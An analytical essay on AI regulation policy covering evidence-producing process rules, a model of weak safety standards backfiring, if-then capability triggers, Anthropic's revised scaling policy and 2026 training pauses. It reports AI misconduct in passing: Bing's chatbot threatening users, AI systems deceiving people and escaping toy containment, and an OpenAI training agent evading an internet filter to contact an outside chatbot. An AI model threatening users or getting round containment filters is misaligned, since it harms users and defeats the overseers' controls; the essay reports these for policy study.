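In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and his colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules, because those rules supply the missing evidence.

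Good evidence may not appear by itself. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it, so other developers could learn little from it. Researchers also tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure, and many of them have taken money from the companies that new rules would affect.

Casper and his co-authors also warn that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. These cases show that demands for more evidence can delay badly needed rules, but not that such demands are always wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, whereas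 the evidence on many AI risks is still thin.

The 15 regulatory goals in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* include registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Developers would also have to document whether and how they could shut a system down. Another goal is to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers they know about, because a plaintiff could use the document against them. If every developer had to keep such records, a developer with unusually thin records would look bad in court. Companies might still fill the records with bland wording.

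In February 2025, Casper and his co-authors compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US against these goals and found that all seven could do much more. Some have since made progress, for instance through California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

They criticise an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who demand strong evidence only for "highly committal policy" and also favour incident reporting. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. Someone who wants to defer restrictions on AI can, without contradiction, support rules that produce evidence.

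### What is the evidence worth?

The earlier example of a regulator deciding whether to wait a year gives a rough answer. Waiting had an expected cost of 3 if she learned the truth and 10 if she learned nothing, plus any permanent damage in either case. Learning the truth was therefore worth 7, as long as little of the damage was permanent. A reporting duty with a 50% chance of revealing the truth would be worth 3.5, so she should impose one if it costs less than that, which is about a third of the full rule's cost of 10. The duty would also strengthen the case for delaying the full rule, because she would be more likely to learn something by waiting.

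Casper and colleagues expect the burden to be light for the largest developers, which have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. It would be heavier for small firms. A $100,000 risk assessment would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year, but a negligible share of OpenAI's. Revenue thresholds like California's $500 million avoid this problem, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also recommends exempting smaller developers. Governments could still require exempt firms to report serious incidents, which would cost them less than a yearly assessment because a firm with no incidents would have little to file.

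Developers may also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary. That is mostly fair, though an agency that collects reports may also develop an interest in expanding its powers.

### How weak rules can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how modest safety standards could make AI less safe if they apply to the businesses that use AI but not to the companies that build the models. Some governments might prefer to begin with such standards.

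In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general-purpose model and makes it somewhat safe. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the model and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If they share it equally, their profits are:

developer's profit = ½s − a²

specialist's profit = ½s − (s − a)²

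Here a is the safety the developer provides and s is the safety of the finished product. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, the two companies spend least when they divide the work. With no rule, each contributes 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.50.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because the specialist must make up the whole amount or leave the market. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the developer's profit rises. The formulas give these results for several possible rules:

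| Minimum safety required | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 from the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

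A standard of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. A standard below about 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer then earns more by carrying on as before. When the government regulates both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than without rules. Each company wanted the other to invest more in safety, but neither could enforce a promise to do so without regulation.

Laufer and his co-authors prove that whenever the two companies share revenue in fixed proportions, some weak standard that applies only to the specialist will backfire. They have no data on how often this happens, and their simplest model assumes that customers pay for safety. The result also applies only to minimum safety standards. A duty to report incidents doesn't require a specialist to reach any level of safety, so it doesn't give the developer the same excuse to cut back. But the model is a good reason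 not to assume that a weak standard for hospitals and banks is a harmless first step.

### A trigger written out

Another way to act early is to agree on a trigger, an observable result that will bring a restriction into force. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes this approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a trigger. It protects those who expect the danger soon, and those who expect it late or never can assume the agreement will require little more than testing.

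Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical, biological and similar weapons:

| Part | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Test how much the model could help a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise |
| Threshold | The person would have a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage |
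| Action | Offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting this help, and store it where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights |
| Deadline | Have these protections ready before releasing or even storing such a model |

Karnofsky (2024) proposes six possible triggers in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argues for publishing imperfect safety rules early and improving them through use, much as companies do with software. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, so he now works for a company that such rules would bind.

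The hardest part is measuring whether a model is dangerous. Nobody can test this directly, because that would involve making a weapon. Researchers could have volunteers attempt similar but harmless laboratory work, which is slow and expensive. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.

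A trigger also has to come early enough. If capabilities grow at a steady exponential rate, the latest safe level for the trigger is:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^((test interval + preparation time)/doubling time)

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months, needs eight months to build the safeguards, and capabilities double every four months. The trigger must then be set at one eleventh of the dangerous level. If the developer has to stop training at the trigger, only the six months between tests matter, and the trigger can be set at about a third of that level.

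Real capabilities can't be measured on such a neat scale. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety margin, but the company dropped the fixed number in 2024 because its tests weren't precise enough to justify one. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that frequent testing left staff too little time to improve the tests.

Karnofsky thinks triggers are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. They may still work where someone can measure the build-up, but only with a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of noticing a 6-point drop in doctors' detection rate, like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, a hospital would need about 800 examinations before introducing AI and 800 after. For a 3-point drop, it would need about 3,400 before and 3,400 after. A trigger for lost skills is therefore useful only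 if hospitals start collecting data before they rely on AI.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adopted its first if-then policy in September 2023. It promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The policy had some success. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against misuse, including software to block dangerous requests and answers about weapons. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the policy pushed the company to develop these safeguards at a reasonable cost.

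The same document explains why Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain results persuaded few people. It also feared that it could not meet the strictest security requirements alone.

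Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all competitors at that level have strong safety measures. It says it may pause in other cases too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive defended the change by saying unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

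Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause for developers whose less careful competitors were about to overtake them. Anthropic went further and dropped the general promise, even though it said that a world where it paused while careless competitors pressed ahead "has not yet arisen". A pledge is a poor substitute for a rule if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

Triggers can also lose force without anyone formally dropping them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical trigger written in 2020 that would have paused AI development once AI appeared to deceive people, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act on its own. AI systems have since done all of these things, and development has continued. People in 2020 might have set the threshold too low, and it can be right to move a trigger as evidence improves.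 But a company that would lose money by stopping is badly placed to decide when to move it. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research, one of its most important thresholds, in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

A law could give that decision to a regulator or to independent assessors. In 2024 Karnofsky thought if-then commitments might be ready to become regulations in about two years, but the tests still don't seem reliable enough. Companies' proposals don't solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for federal rules because it gives much more detail on how to override state laws than on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who should assess it.

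### Laws with an end date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires someone to examine whether the law is working, and the law stays in force in the meantime. An essay in Lawfare criticizes many state AI laws for lacking sunset clauses and doing too little to collect data on whether they work. For example, it suggests that constant on-screen notices may teach people to ignore important ones.

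Temporary laws often outlive their end dates. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020. Britain brought back income tax as a temporary measure in 1842, and Parliament still renews it every year.

Other sunset clauses do work. Texas has reviewed its state agencies on a fixed schedule since the late 1970s and has abolished about 40 of them outright. The US ban on many semi-automatic rifles and large magazines began in 1994 and lapsed ten years later because Congress didn't renew it. These cases are well known, not representative, so we can't infer from them how often temporary laws lapse.

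The weapons ban also shows that a law can expire before anyone knows whether it worked. Congress had exempted guns and magazines already in circulation. There were so many of them that researchers evaluating the ban for the Justice Department thought it was too early to judge its effects. A temporary AI law that exempted existing systems could have the same problem.

The choice between a sunset clause and a review clause depends on what happens when a legislature fails to act. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rule will prove worthwhile, and legislators act on the evidence half the time. A sunset clause then carries a 35% chance of losing a good rule, while a review clause carries a 15% chance of keeping a bad one. The sunset clause is better only if keeping a bad rule does more than 2.3 times as much damage as losing a good one.

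A sunset clause therefore makes most sense for expensive rules of doubtful value, while a review clause is better for cheap reporting duties, particularly if legislators will need the reports to decide whether to renew another rule.

### Releasing AI in stages

Governments can also require developers to release AI gradually and to show that they can withdraw it. This applies the idea behind adaptive speed limits to a single product. For instance, a company might offer a new chatbot first to 10,000 testers, then to 1% of its users, and then to everyone.

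Suppose the chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 testers will be harmed. If the company has 700 million users, releasing the chatbot to 1% of them would harm about 70 people, which might be enough for someone to notice. Releasing it to everyone at once would harm about 7,000. A harm that takes six months to appear would still go unnoticed in a two-week stage, however many people took part.

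Casper and his co-authors want developers to document their shutdown procedures, but documentation doesn't prove that the procedures work or that users will accept a withdrawal. Users objected when OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o. Regular days without AI, like those at the Polish clinics, would test whether a hospital could still manage without it.

Staged release does not help once a developer has published a model's weights. It also starts too late to prevent some harms, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during testing.

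### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently shown that they can pause some of their work and resume it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held off until 28 August on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It had also paused other reinforcement learning for two weeks that month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

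OpenAI lifted its restrictions fairly easily. But on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The incident shows that a pause of a few weeks had not fixed the wider problem, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, because the agent may not have been part of the run that had been on hold.

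Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the decision. It could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

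Anthropic is using the delay mainly to prepare. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and improving its protection against theft. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), though it found at least some of them before announcing the delay. Nobody outside the company can yet say how much safer the next model will be.

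Six weeks is a modest delay. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by about 27% in that time. But leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so even a short pause can erase much of a developer's lead. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the resulting delays costly. The company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what a pause costs.

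These pauses show that developers can stop and restart training, which weakens the claim that any restriction would be irreversible. They are much weaker evidence that a government could impose a pause, because the companies chose the timing and conditions. Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, so a company may stop without a binding pledge, but nobody can count on it.

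In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but calls for legislation to slow development. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first, which could show what companies give up by waiting and whether two weeks is long enough to find any problems.
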